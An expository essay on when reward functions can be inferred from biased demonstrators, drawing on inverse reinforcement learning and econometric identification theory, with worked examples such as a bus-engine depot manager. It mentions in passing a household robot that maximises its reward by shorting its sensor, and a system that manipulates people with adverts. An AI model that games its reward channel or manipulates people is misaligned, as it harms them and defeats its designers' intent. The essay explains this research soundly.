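# When a reward function can be identified from demonstrators with unknown biases

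## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Reward inference means working out what a person or other agent, the *demonstrator*, values by watching what they do. The observer wants to recover the demonstrator's *reward function*, which gives the value to the demonstrator of each action in each situation; economists call it flow utility. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists some typical cases. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers. A health researcher studies doctors' treatment decisions to find out how they trade risk against benefit. An engineer records expert helicopter pilots so that a machine can learn to fly as they do. In each case, the observer can see the situations, the choices and what happened next, but not the reward itself.

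People put things off, misjudge odds and cling to first impressions, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and the errors they make. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to separate the two, usually without knowing beforehand what the errors are. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of a physician who fixes on an early diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure. An observer who took this for a considered judgement would conclude that the physician cares little about catching heart failure, and a machine built to serve that supposed aim would keep missing it.

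### The parts of the model

Economists and machine-learning researchers both describe the demonstrator with a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choice in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. For a physician who sees the same patient every week, the *state* is the patient's condition at a visit, along with anything else that affects what happens next. The *actions* are the available treatments. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each condition next week, given this week's condition and treatment. The reward r(s, a) is the value the physician places on giving treatment a in state s.

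Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t weeks away is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The total value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the demonstrator can expect afterwards.

A *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability of each action in each state. Economists call these numbers conditional choice probabilities, and an observer can estimate them by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The *planner*, a term from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is the map from a reward function to a policy. It contains all of the demonstrator's rationality and biases. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) builds imperfect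 planners by altering one step of the perfect calculation at a time. Reducing the weight on future value produces a greedy planner that favours immediate reward, inflating the chances of good outcomes produces an optimistic one, and distorting the rewards before planning starts can produce loss aversion.

Inferring the wrong reward function can harm the demonstrator if a system then optimizes it. The usual measure of this harm is *regret*, the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one.

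### The softmax planner

By far the most common assumption about the planner is that people are roughly rational, with some noise. The *softmax planner* chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The sum runs over all actions b open to the demonstrator in state s, and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ falls towards zero the planner always picks the best action; as it grows very large, every action becomes equally likely. Machine-learning papers often write β for 1/σ and call it the rationality parameter. Taking logarithms gives a more convenient form for two actions a and b:

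log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/σ

The left side is the *log-odds* of choosing a over b. With σ = 1, a demonstrator who values two actions equally picks each half the time. If one action is worth 1 more than the other, the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, 88% of the time. Larger mistakes are therefore rarer than smaller ones, which is a sensible first guess about people.

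The formula appears in many places under different names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies it with the multinomial logit model, the Gibbs measure and, for choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies it by starting from a person who settles for good enough, so that their expected reward falls short of the best by some fixed amount. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the paper selects the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random, because any other would add an assumption about the person. The result is the softmax planner, which is noisier when the shortfall is larger.

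This argument applies when the observer knows only that people choose imperfectly, but psychologists know more about how they do so. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that noise cannot account for people's systematic departures from the best choice, such as loss aversion, anchoring and framing effects. Softmax noise makes a demonstrator less consistent, but it never makes them choose the worse of two actions more often than the better one, as a bias can.

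Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour has become a practical problem in training language models, where raters compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward function to their preferences with the softmax formula. Horter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known puzzle from psychology. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A developer who fits the softmax formula to these answers will conclude that people value the wrong answer more, and hiring more raters will only strengthen that conclusion.

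### Two fields with nearly the same mathematics

Economists arrived at this model first, in the 1980s, when they began to infer utilities from sequences of choices among finitely many options, a field they call *dynamic discrete choice* (DDC). *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the machine-learning field that infers a reward function from behaviour, began in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that, despite their separate origins, they now use closely similar mathematics. Kang proves that, under matching choices of scale, the standard DDC model and the maximum-entropy form of IRL satisfy the same equations, so the same reward function produces the same policy in both.

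The two fields explain the randomness in choices differently. In a DDC model the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and choices look random because each option carries a small extra payoff that changes every time and that only the demonstrator sees. Maximum-entropy IRL instead gives the demonstrator a bonus for acting unpredictably, though Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why a person would want one. Kang points out that no record of states and actions can show which account is right. For a single choice, plain error would also produce the same data. If someone takes the option with the lower estimated value 27% of the time, the economists' model treats each of those choices as correct given payoffs the observer couldn't see, whereas if the noise is error, each was a mistake. So even the standard formula, applied to the simplest data, cannot determine how rational the demonstrator is.

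The fields also want the reward for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict how behaviour and welfare would change under conditions nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish car owners want from how they bought and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. IRL researchers usually want to give the reward to a machine that will act on it. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality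 by 16 to 24%.

A reward function that includes a few of people's biases can sometimes still give good forecasts, provided that people have the same biases in the new situation. But those biases are a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to do what people want, or for an economist who says that a tax makes people better off. Machine learning and economics both began with methods that assume demonstrators are rational. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on adapting those methods to people who are not, or on distinguishing an inability to optimize from mistaken beliefs.

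### One choice with two explanations

A small example shows the difficulty. A person repeatedly chooses between option A, which is worth u to them immediately, and option B, which is worth 2 to them later. They multiply later payoffs by a weight d and use a softmax planner with σ = 1, so the log-odds of choosing A are u − 2d.

The observer knows all of this except u and d. They watch for a long time and find that the person chooses A 73% of the time. The log-odds are therefore 1, and so

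u = 1 + 2d

Assume for now that a later payoff does the person just as much good as an immediate one, so that any d below 1 is impatience that works against their own interests. If d = 1, then u = 3, and A is the better option. If d = 0.25, then u = 1.5, so B is better, and the person usually picks A only because they give the future a quarter of the weight it deserves. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but an adviser who trusts the first should encourage the person to keep taking A, while one who trusts the second should steer them towards B.

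| Weight d on later payoffs | Implied worth u of A | Better option | Predicted share choosing A if B's worth rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A, by 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | equal | 62% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | B, by 0.5 | 68% |
| 0 | 1 | B, by 1 | 73% |

The third column also gives the regret from bad advice. Sending the person to A when d is 0.25 gives a regret of 0.5 each time, and sending them to B when d is 1 gives a regret of 1. Some forecasts are affected too. If the worth of A rises by 1, every row predicts that A's share will climb to 88%. If the worth of B rises to 3, the predictions differ between rows, because the effect of that change depends on d.

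Perhaps the person simply cares less about the later payoff, and would say so after any amount of reflection. Then d = 0.25 belongs to the reward function rather than the planner, B is worth only 0.5 to them, and A is the right choice. Even an observer who knew the value of d would still need a view about which departures from weighting the two payoffs equally count as errors.

### What unlimited data could settle

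More observations would not help in the example, because the problem is what econometricians call identification, not estimation. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits Tjalling Koopmans with first formalizing this distinction in 1949. *Estimation* concerns what can be learned from a finite sample. A hundred observed choices would pin down the log-odds of choosing A to within about 0.44 either way, and ten thousand to within about 0.04. *Identification* concerns what would remain unknown even with an infinite sample. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. In the example, the log-odds are identified, but neither u nor d is. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, notes that identification logically comes before estimation, since no statistical method can converge on a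 number that unlimited data would leave undetermined.

Data can be useful without determining a quantity exactly, because they can rule out some of its possible values. Economists call this *partial identification*, in contrast to the *point identification* of a single value, and the values that remain possible form the *identified set*. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only the share of their budgets that people spend on food. If the average is 30%, the average share for clothing could be anything from 0 to 70%. Manski writes that researchers treated identification as all or nothing for most of the twentieth century.

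In the example, the identified set contains every pair of u and d with u = 1 + 2d. If d could be any number, so could u. If the observer assumes that the person gives later payoffs a weight d between 0 (none) and 1 (full), u must lie between 1 and 3. B is worth 2, so the observer still can't tell which option to recommend. If the observer also has good reason to think that d is at least 0.6, then u is at least 2.2 and A is the better option, even though the observer doesn't know either number exactly.

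All of these steps assumed that the form of the planner was known, except for one number. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. Even complete knowledge of the planner does not always solve the problem, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour when choices unfold over time. The observer therefore has to add claims about the reward function or the planner that observation alone cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Which assumptions about the demonstrator rule out enough explanations to be useful, and how much could go wrong if they are false?

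## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed an idealised version of the problem in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* because real observers have far less data and computing power, but he still considered it wide open.

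The table already predicts the person perfectly, so more accurate prediction can't help. Prediction alone would take a machine "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", as Christiano puts it. To do better than the person, a machine needs information about which actions were mistakes, and the table doesn't contain it. A crude account of people's mistakes may be good enough for driving, but Christiano doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

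Choosing the model that predicts behaviour most accurately can favour the wrong goal. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could do worse if it contains small errors about how the person plans.

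### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer much the same advantages. The observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy π exactly, so watching longer would add nothing. For simplicity, they assume that the policy is deterministic, with one action in each state, and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R) of a planner p and a reward function R. The pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, meaning that a demonstrator with that planner and reward function would act exactly as observed.

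Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. The observed behaviour therefore excludes no reward function, and it excludes only planners that could not have produced it.

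Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. To judge how well a reward function R explains the behaviour, a Bayesian observer would calculate

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners p. The last term is the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without it the sum is undefined, and the behaviour can't supply it.

A planner that ignores its input is an odd account of a person. It appears in one of three *degenerate* explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, each of which attributes the behaviour entirely to the planner or entirely to the reward function. The physician who misses signs of heart failure might want nothing and follow π by rote. They might want, at every visit, to do exactly what they do, including missing the heart failure. Or they might dislike whatever they do more than any alternative and have a planner that always picks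 the most disliked action.

The true explanation also has an equally detailed *sign-flipped twin*. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then plans as p would. If (p, R) is the true pair, then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. The twin reproduces every hesitation and bias of the physician, but its reward function is the opposite of the true one.

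| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a machine would do if it optimized this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | p, with the physician's actual biases | R | Improve on the physician's treatment |
| Sign-flipped twin | −p | −R | Bring about what the physician most wants to avoid |
| Indifferent | Returns π for any reward | 0 everywhere | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
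| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the physician does, 0 otherwise | Copy the physician |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the physician does, 0 otherwise | Anything the physician would not do |

The earlier choice between options A and B gives a numerical example of the twin. A person who gives later payoffs full weight, and for whom A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, picks A 73% of the time with a softmax planner. For a second person, A is worth −3 and B is worth −2, but their planner favours lower values, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(−Q). The weights are again e³ and e², so this person also picks A 73% of the time. Without the noise, both would pick A every time. No number of further choices would let an observer tell the two people apart, even though A is better than B by 1 for the first person and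 worse by 1 for the second.

### What the ambiguity can cost

A theorem from related work limits how well an observer can do by giving up on finding the true reward function and looking for a policy that does tolerably well whatever that function is. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied machines learning from a reward signal that may be false. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot knows nothing about how its readings go wrong, it has no reason to trust the reward for baking cakes over the reward for standing in the shower.

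Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to biased demonstrators, whose behaviour is a corrupted version of the best policy for their true reward. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

The proof relies on mirror images. Take any reward function R. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy can earn under R, m the lowest, and V the total that the machine's policy earns. The machine's regret under R is M − V. Under −R all totals change sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine earns −V, and its regret is V − m. Adding the two regrets gives

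(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m

so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. Choosing the R for which this difference is largest gives the theorem. Everitt and colleagues use the same argument for rewards between 0 and 1, pairing each reward r with 1 − r.

In the A/B example, M − m is 1. Recommending A gives a regret of 0 if the person is a maximizer and 1 if they are a minimizer. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 0.5 in both cases. No other strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret, but a coin toss is useless as advice. An observer who picks one of the twins and fully optimizes its reward will suffer the whole loss instead of half if they picked the wrong one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, which states that no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the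 attainable value if the possible rewards include enough pairs of opposites.

These are worst cases over all the reward functions that the observer can't exclude, including one for a physician who wants patients to die. The loss an observer should expect depends on how likely each explanation is, so the worst cases don't determine it. Most people would call the murderous physician absurd, so the natural next step is to look for a general principle that makes such explanations improbable.

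### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and this preference gets around most impossibility theorems of this kind. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, thought its main contribution was to show that preferring the simplest explanation fails here. The reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues.

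Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs a description of the object. A *simplicity prior* assigns higher probability to explanations with shorter programs before any evidence is considered. In the usual version, each additional bit of length halves the probability.

The degenerate explanations look contrived, so one might expect them to need long programs. In fact, a short program can turn any compatible pair (p, R) into each of them:

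- For the indifferent explanation, apply p to R to get π, write a planner that always returns π, and attach a reward of zero.
- For the greedy explanation, apply p to R to get π, write a reward function that gives 1 for following π, and attach the greedy planner.
- For the anti-greedy explanation, do the same and then reverse both signs.
- For the sign-flipped twin, reverse both signs of the original pair.

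A greedy planner needs only a short loop that finds the highest reward, and reversing a sign takes a symbol or two. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if each of these four constructions adds at most c bits to the complexity of a pair.

Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair, and let K be its complexity. Applying the first construction to it gives the indifferent explanation, which therefore has a complexity of at most K + c. The same bound holds for the greedy and anti-greedy explanations, so all three are within c bits of the simplest explanation. Reversing both signs of the twin restores the original pair, so their complexities differ by at most c bits.

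All of this is proved for any c-reasonable language, but the proofs leave open whether the explanation that people would endorse is also close to minimum complexity. If it were, simplicity would give no way to choose between it and the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the endorsed explanation is considerably more complex, so that simplicity counts against it. They support this with informal arguments.

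Human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to give the size of this bias for each product and each person. Judgements about what counts as a bias are also unstable. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about risky choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, without success.

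These arguments make it plausible that the endorsed explanation is complex, but the policy is complex too, and only the difference in complexity matters. If people have something like goals and work out their actions from them in a biased way, the shortest program for their behaviour may well contain the true planner and the true reward. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain them as well, and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the endorsed pair holds information that π lacks, because it determines how far the person falls short of the best policy in every state. In the degenerate explanations this shortfall is trivial, since it is always zero for the indifferent and greedy ones and the same at every step for the anti-greedy one. A short program might still compute the true shortfalls from π, in which case the extra information would add very little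 complexity. Nobody has found such a program or the shortest program for human behaviour, so the conjecture remains open.

Whether or not the conjecture holds, and even if the endorsed explanation is the simplest of all, an explanation with the opposite reward function is at most c bits longer than it.

How much this matters depends on the size of c. If each bit halves the probability, a gap of 10 bits gives odds of about a thousand to one, so the two pairs are not close to tied. The NeurIPS reviewer raised a version of this concern about the draft and asked for an upper limit on the constant. The published paper gives no number, and calls a language reasonable if c seems intuitively low enough. For the twin, c should be tiny, since the pairs differ by two minus signs. The twin might take a few more symbols than the original if the programmer writes rewards as benefits, and a few fewer if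 the programmer writes them as costs.

The result also depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a simplicity prior would pick out the true pair in a language that represents it with the single character 0, but designing that language would require already knowing the answer. The complexities assigned by any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

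Other measures of simplicity seem to do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't disadvantage the indifferent explanation, which runs about as fast as π itself. Penalizing only complex reward functions favours a reward of zero, and penalizing only complex planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy ones. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not an explanation that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest. Rohin Shah, introducing an earlier version of the argument by Armstrong, cautioned that the proof applies specifically to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah considered it only suggestive for regularization, the penalties that machine-learning researchers put on complicated models.

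Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that existing methods, with their usual penalties, perform well even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward. That is a fair point when the aim is to match the demonstrator. The greedy explanation would do that perfectly, because a machine that optimizes its reward copies everything the person does. But copying everything is a problem when the machine is supposed to correct the person's mistakes.

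Simplicity serves physicists well, even though they face a similar ambiguity. They could describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists have two advantages over an observer trying to infer a demonstrator's reward. Different ways of dividing the same history into laws and starting conditions give the same predictions, so for many purposes the division doesn't matter, whereas the observer has to separate reward from bias correctly. Physicists can also set up new starting conditions and check which laws still hold. The nearest equivalent for the observer is to change the demonstrator's environment.

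### Observing more environments

Rawat and Rust report that when the observer knows the planner, two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that changing the environment can fail when the planner is unknown. Their planner can be any map, so it may behave one way in the first environment and in an unrelated way in the second. An indifferent planner could return whatever policy the observer saw in each. The same conclusion follows if the description of the state includes the environment, because many environments then become one large environment and the first theorem applies to it.

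A real person presumably doesn't switch to an unrelated way of thinking whenever circumstances change. So suppose the planner must be one fixed algorithm that takes in the reward function and the transition probabilities and applies the same steps everywhere. This is a substantial restriction. Consider a commuter who takes the motorway until roadworks slow it down, then switches to a back road. A greedy planner with a fixed reward for taking the motorway at that junction would keep taking it, so the observer can reject that explanation. The observer can also reject a planner that always returns the original policy. Both explanations can fit the behaviour only if they are allowed to refer to the roadworks directly, as in a commuter who wants to take the motorway when it is clear and the back road when it isn't, with no interest in arriving on time.

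This restriction doesn't rule out the sign-flipped twin, because −p is a fixed algorithm whenever p is. The twin describes a commuter who wants to arrive as late as possible but whose planner always works against that goal. In the A/B example, suppose the worth of B to the maximizer rises from 2 to 3, so that its worth to the minimizer falls from −2 to −3. The maximizer and the minimizer now both choose A 50% of the time. The same change did help earlier to determine how much weight the person gives to later payoffs. Once the observer has settled the form of the planner, new environments can be used to measure a bias, but they can't show whether the planner favours more reward or less.

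### Assuming that people get what they want

The obvious way to eliminate the twin is to assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want. One commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* suggests also assuming simplicity, arguing that if human values are simple and human behaviour is good at fulfilling them, an observer should be able to work out what they are. The reply is that the observer will get them wrong, because the simplest values are none at all. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes a similar suggestion and then points out another weakness. The method tends to find simple intermediate goals, so it might identify money as the goal of a parent who saves for a child's education.

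A comment on *Reward learning summary*, a short outline of the argument, contains a more exact proposal, which is to score each planner by the average reward it would earn if its reward function were drawn at random, with simpler functions more likely. Planners with high scores are then treated as more probable. The commenter calls this an evolutionary prior because minds that are good at getting things are more likely to exist. An indifferent planner scores poorly because its behaviour does not depend on its reward function. If every reward function is as likely as its negative, −p scores as far below zero as p scores above it, so the prior also favours the true pair over its twin.

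This prior gives the perfect planner the highest score, and that planner can fit any behaviour when paired with a reward for doing whatever the person does. An observer who relied heavily on the prior would tend to treat every mistake as a preference, so the people in the Linda puzzle would again seem to value the wrong answer.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines how much a demonstrator's competence reveals when the demonstrator is still learning to act well. The observer assumes only that the demonstrator is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the preferred action in each state, but in general cannot tell how the other actions compare. Under a stronger assumption, such as a softmax planner, the observer can also bound the error in the inferred reward, depending on how often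 the demonstrator visited each state. Systematic biases violate that stronger assumption.

### How people read each other's goals

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. One commenter on the post by Armstrong points out that markets and relationships depend on this ability, though another replies that it works mainly between people who are already alike. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can make these judgements, but say the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Observers who agree must therefore share normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

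People can agree on these assumptions and still be wrong. When the psychologist Joan Miller asked Americans and Indians to explain the same behaviour, they gave systematically different explanations, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of what a person is. An observer who relies on human judgement therefore has to choose whose judgement to use.

Asking people what they want does not avoid this problem, because their answers are behaviour too, and every compatible pair already accounts for them. In the greedy explanation, the physician says "I want my patients to live" because saying so earns the reward. To treat the statement as evidence about the physician's goals, the observer has to assume that the physician is sincere and knows their own goals. *Reward learning summary* recommends assumptions of this sort, based on people's own accounts of their values and their rationality,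 but warns that values would remain vague and open to manipulation.

Looking inside the demonstrator's head may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he must have the tens. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, and so are her beliefs about who will win, so she acts the same way in both. Reading the algorithm in Alice's head could show which case is true, since she calculates the odds from the cards in the first and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

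This would work only if the observer knew what the parts of the algorithm stand for. A variable in a program might be called "chance of winning", but nothing in a brain has a label. Even complete knowledge of a mechanism can leave its goal uncertain, as a simpler example by Armstrong shows. A machine is programmed only to press one button over and over, and to change to a second button, or back again, whenever someone presses a switch. It might want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides it, much as coercive brain surgery would override a person. It might want to press the second button, in which case the switch allows it to. Or the switch might change what it wants. A similar problem arises when a company learns about people from their response to its own advertising. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the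 products, and conclude that they really like the products.

An AI demonstrator's beliefs are hidden as well as its goals, just as Alice's were. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this line of work to AI agents whose internal model of the world is unknown. The aim is to determine which actions an agent might take in a new environment, given everything its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

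Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that, given a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward, data can determine the rest. They see many options between modelling people as softmax planners, which assumes too much, and relying on simplicity alone, which assumes too little. They see promise in a first attempt by Shah and colleagues, who start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit a biased demonstrator.

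## What stays hidden even when the planner is known

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know the planner. Suppose instead that the observer knows it completely. The demonstrator is a softmax planner with correct beliefs about where each action leads, and the observer knows its noise level σ and discount factor δ. The observer has also watched long enough to know the policy and the transition probabilities exactly.

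These assumptions rule out the sign-flipped reward function, because a softmax planner is always more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. But infinitely many reward functions still fit the behaviour perfectly. The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models generally have this ambiguity. Later work has established how large it is and what it takes to remove it.

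### From choice probabilities to values

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backwards from choice probabilities to the values behind them. For a softmax planner, this *Hotz–Miller inversion* only requires rearranging the log-odds formula:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = σ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s))

If σ = 1 and a physician gives patients in a certain condition drug A three times as often as drug B, the value of A exceeds that of B by log 3, or about 1.1.

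The inversion gives the differences between the values of actions in the same state, but not the values themselves. Adding 100 to the value of every treatment for that condition would not change what the physician does. For a single choice with no later consequences, this doesn't matter, and a difference in value is a difference in reward. In a sequence of choices, the value of an action also includes the value of the states it may lead to. The physician might prefer A because it is more pleasant to take, or because it leaves patients in a better condition next week. To separate these reasons, the observer has to compare the values of different conditions, which the inversion does not provide.

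In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent values a policy provides. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent values, n fewer than the number of unknown rewards. For example, a physician with 10 patient conditions and 4 treatments has 40 unknown rewards, but even unlimited observation of the physician's choices provides only 30 independent values.

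The n missing numbers are the values of the states. For a softmax planner, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

where the sum runs over all actions. The softmax formula then becomes σ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus δE[V(s′)], the discounted value of the next state s′, the reward must be

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − δE[V(s′)]

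The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour places no restriction on V. Any choice of one number per state, used as V in the formula, gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. We can check this by adding δE[V(s′)] to both sides, dividing by σ and taking exponentials, which turns the right side into π(a|s) exp(V(s)/σ). Because the probabilities add up to 1, summing over actions gives exp(V(s)/σ), as the definition of V requires.

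The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere, which leaves

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s)

The logarithm of the policy is therefore a reward function that fits perfectly. A demonstrator with this reward function has no reason to think ahead, since every state is worth the same. A physician who plans years ahead can thus look exactly like one who never thinks past today's visit. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a demonstrator who doesn't think ahead.

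### Payments that cancel out

Any two reward functions that fit the same policy differ only in their choice of V. If r is one of them, the others all have the form

r(s, a) + δE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where h can be any function of the state. This change is called *potential shaping*, after a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. It works like a refundable deposit. On moving to a new state, the demonstrator receives a payment that depends on that state, and one step later they pay it back. Over time, every payment cancels except the initial −h(s₀), which depends only on where the demonstrator started. Since no action can affect that term, shaping gives the demonstrator no reason to act differently.

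Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, address the same ambiguity by asking what an economist must specify before the data can determine the rest. In a two-period model, the economist must specify the discount factor, the distribution of the payoffs that only the demonstrator sees, and the present and future value of one reference option. Exactly one set of rewards for the other options then fits the data. A different specification leads to different rewards that fit equally well, so the data can't show which specification is right. Assuming that the process ends at a known date, or that one option ends it for good, does not remove the need to specify the reference option.

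Shaping changes neither the best policy nor the softmax policy, so all the surviving reward functions have the same best policy in the environment where the demonstrator was observed. A machine that optimized any of them there would do at least as well as the demonstrator, even if it used the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy as its reward function. But their best policies can differ once the environment changes, and the reward functions also imply different things about what the demonstrator likes.

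### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. This supplies n numbers, as many as are missing. Kang's example is replacing a bus engine, a decision that Rust studied in 1987.

A simplified version shows how the method works. Each month, a depot manager either runs a bus with its current engine or replaces the engine, which is either good or worn. The next month's engine will be worn if the manager runs the bus and good if the manager replaces the engine. The manager is a softmax planner with δ = 0.9 and σ = 1 who replaces 10% of good engines and 50% of worn ones. The observer assumes that replacing an engine has a reward of 0 in both states.

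Kang sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. The inversion gives the differences in value. Running a good engine is better than replacing it by log 9, or 2.20, and for a worn engine the two actions are equally good.
2. The anchor gives the values of the states. Putting a reward of 0 into the formula for replacement yields V(s) = −log π(replace|s) + 0.9 V(good). For a good engine, this becomes V(good) = 2.303 + 0.9 V(good), so V(good) = 23.03. For a worn engine, V(worn) = 0.693 + 0.9 × 23.03 = 21.42.
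3. The values give the remaining rewards. Running a good engine is worth log 0.9 + 23.03 − 0.9 × 21.42 = 3.65, and running a worn one is worth log 0.5 + 21.42 − 0.9 × 21.42 = 1.45.

The observer concludes that wear lowers the manager's reward by about 2.2 a month. But suppose head office credits the depot with 2.2 for every worn engine it sends back. The anchor is then wrong, because replacing a worn engine has a reward of 2.2. Repeating the calculation with the correct anchor gives a reward of 1.67 for running either a good or a worn engine, so the manager doesn't mind wear and replaces worn engines for the credit. If the credit were 4, the manager would prefer running worn engines to running good ones.

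| Assumption | Run good engine | Replace good engine | Run worn engine | Replace worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement is worth 0 in both states | 3.65 | 0 | 1.45 | 0 |
| Credit of 2.2 for a worn engine | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Credit of 4 for a worn engine | 0.05 | 0 | 1.85 | 4 |
| Tossing a coin earns 0 on average in each state | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
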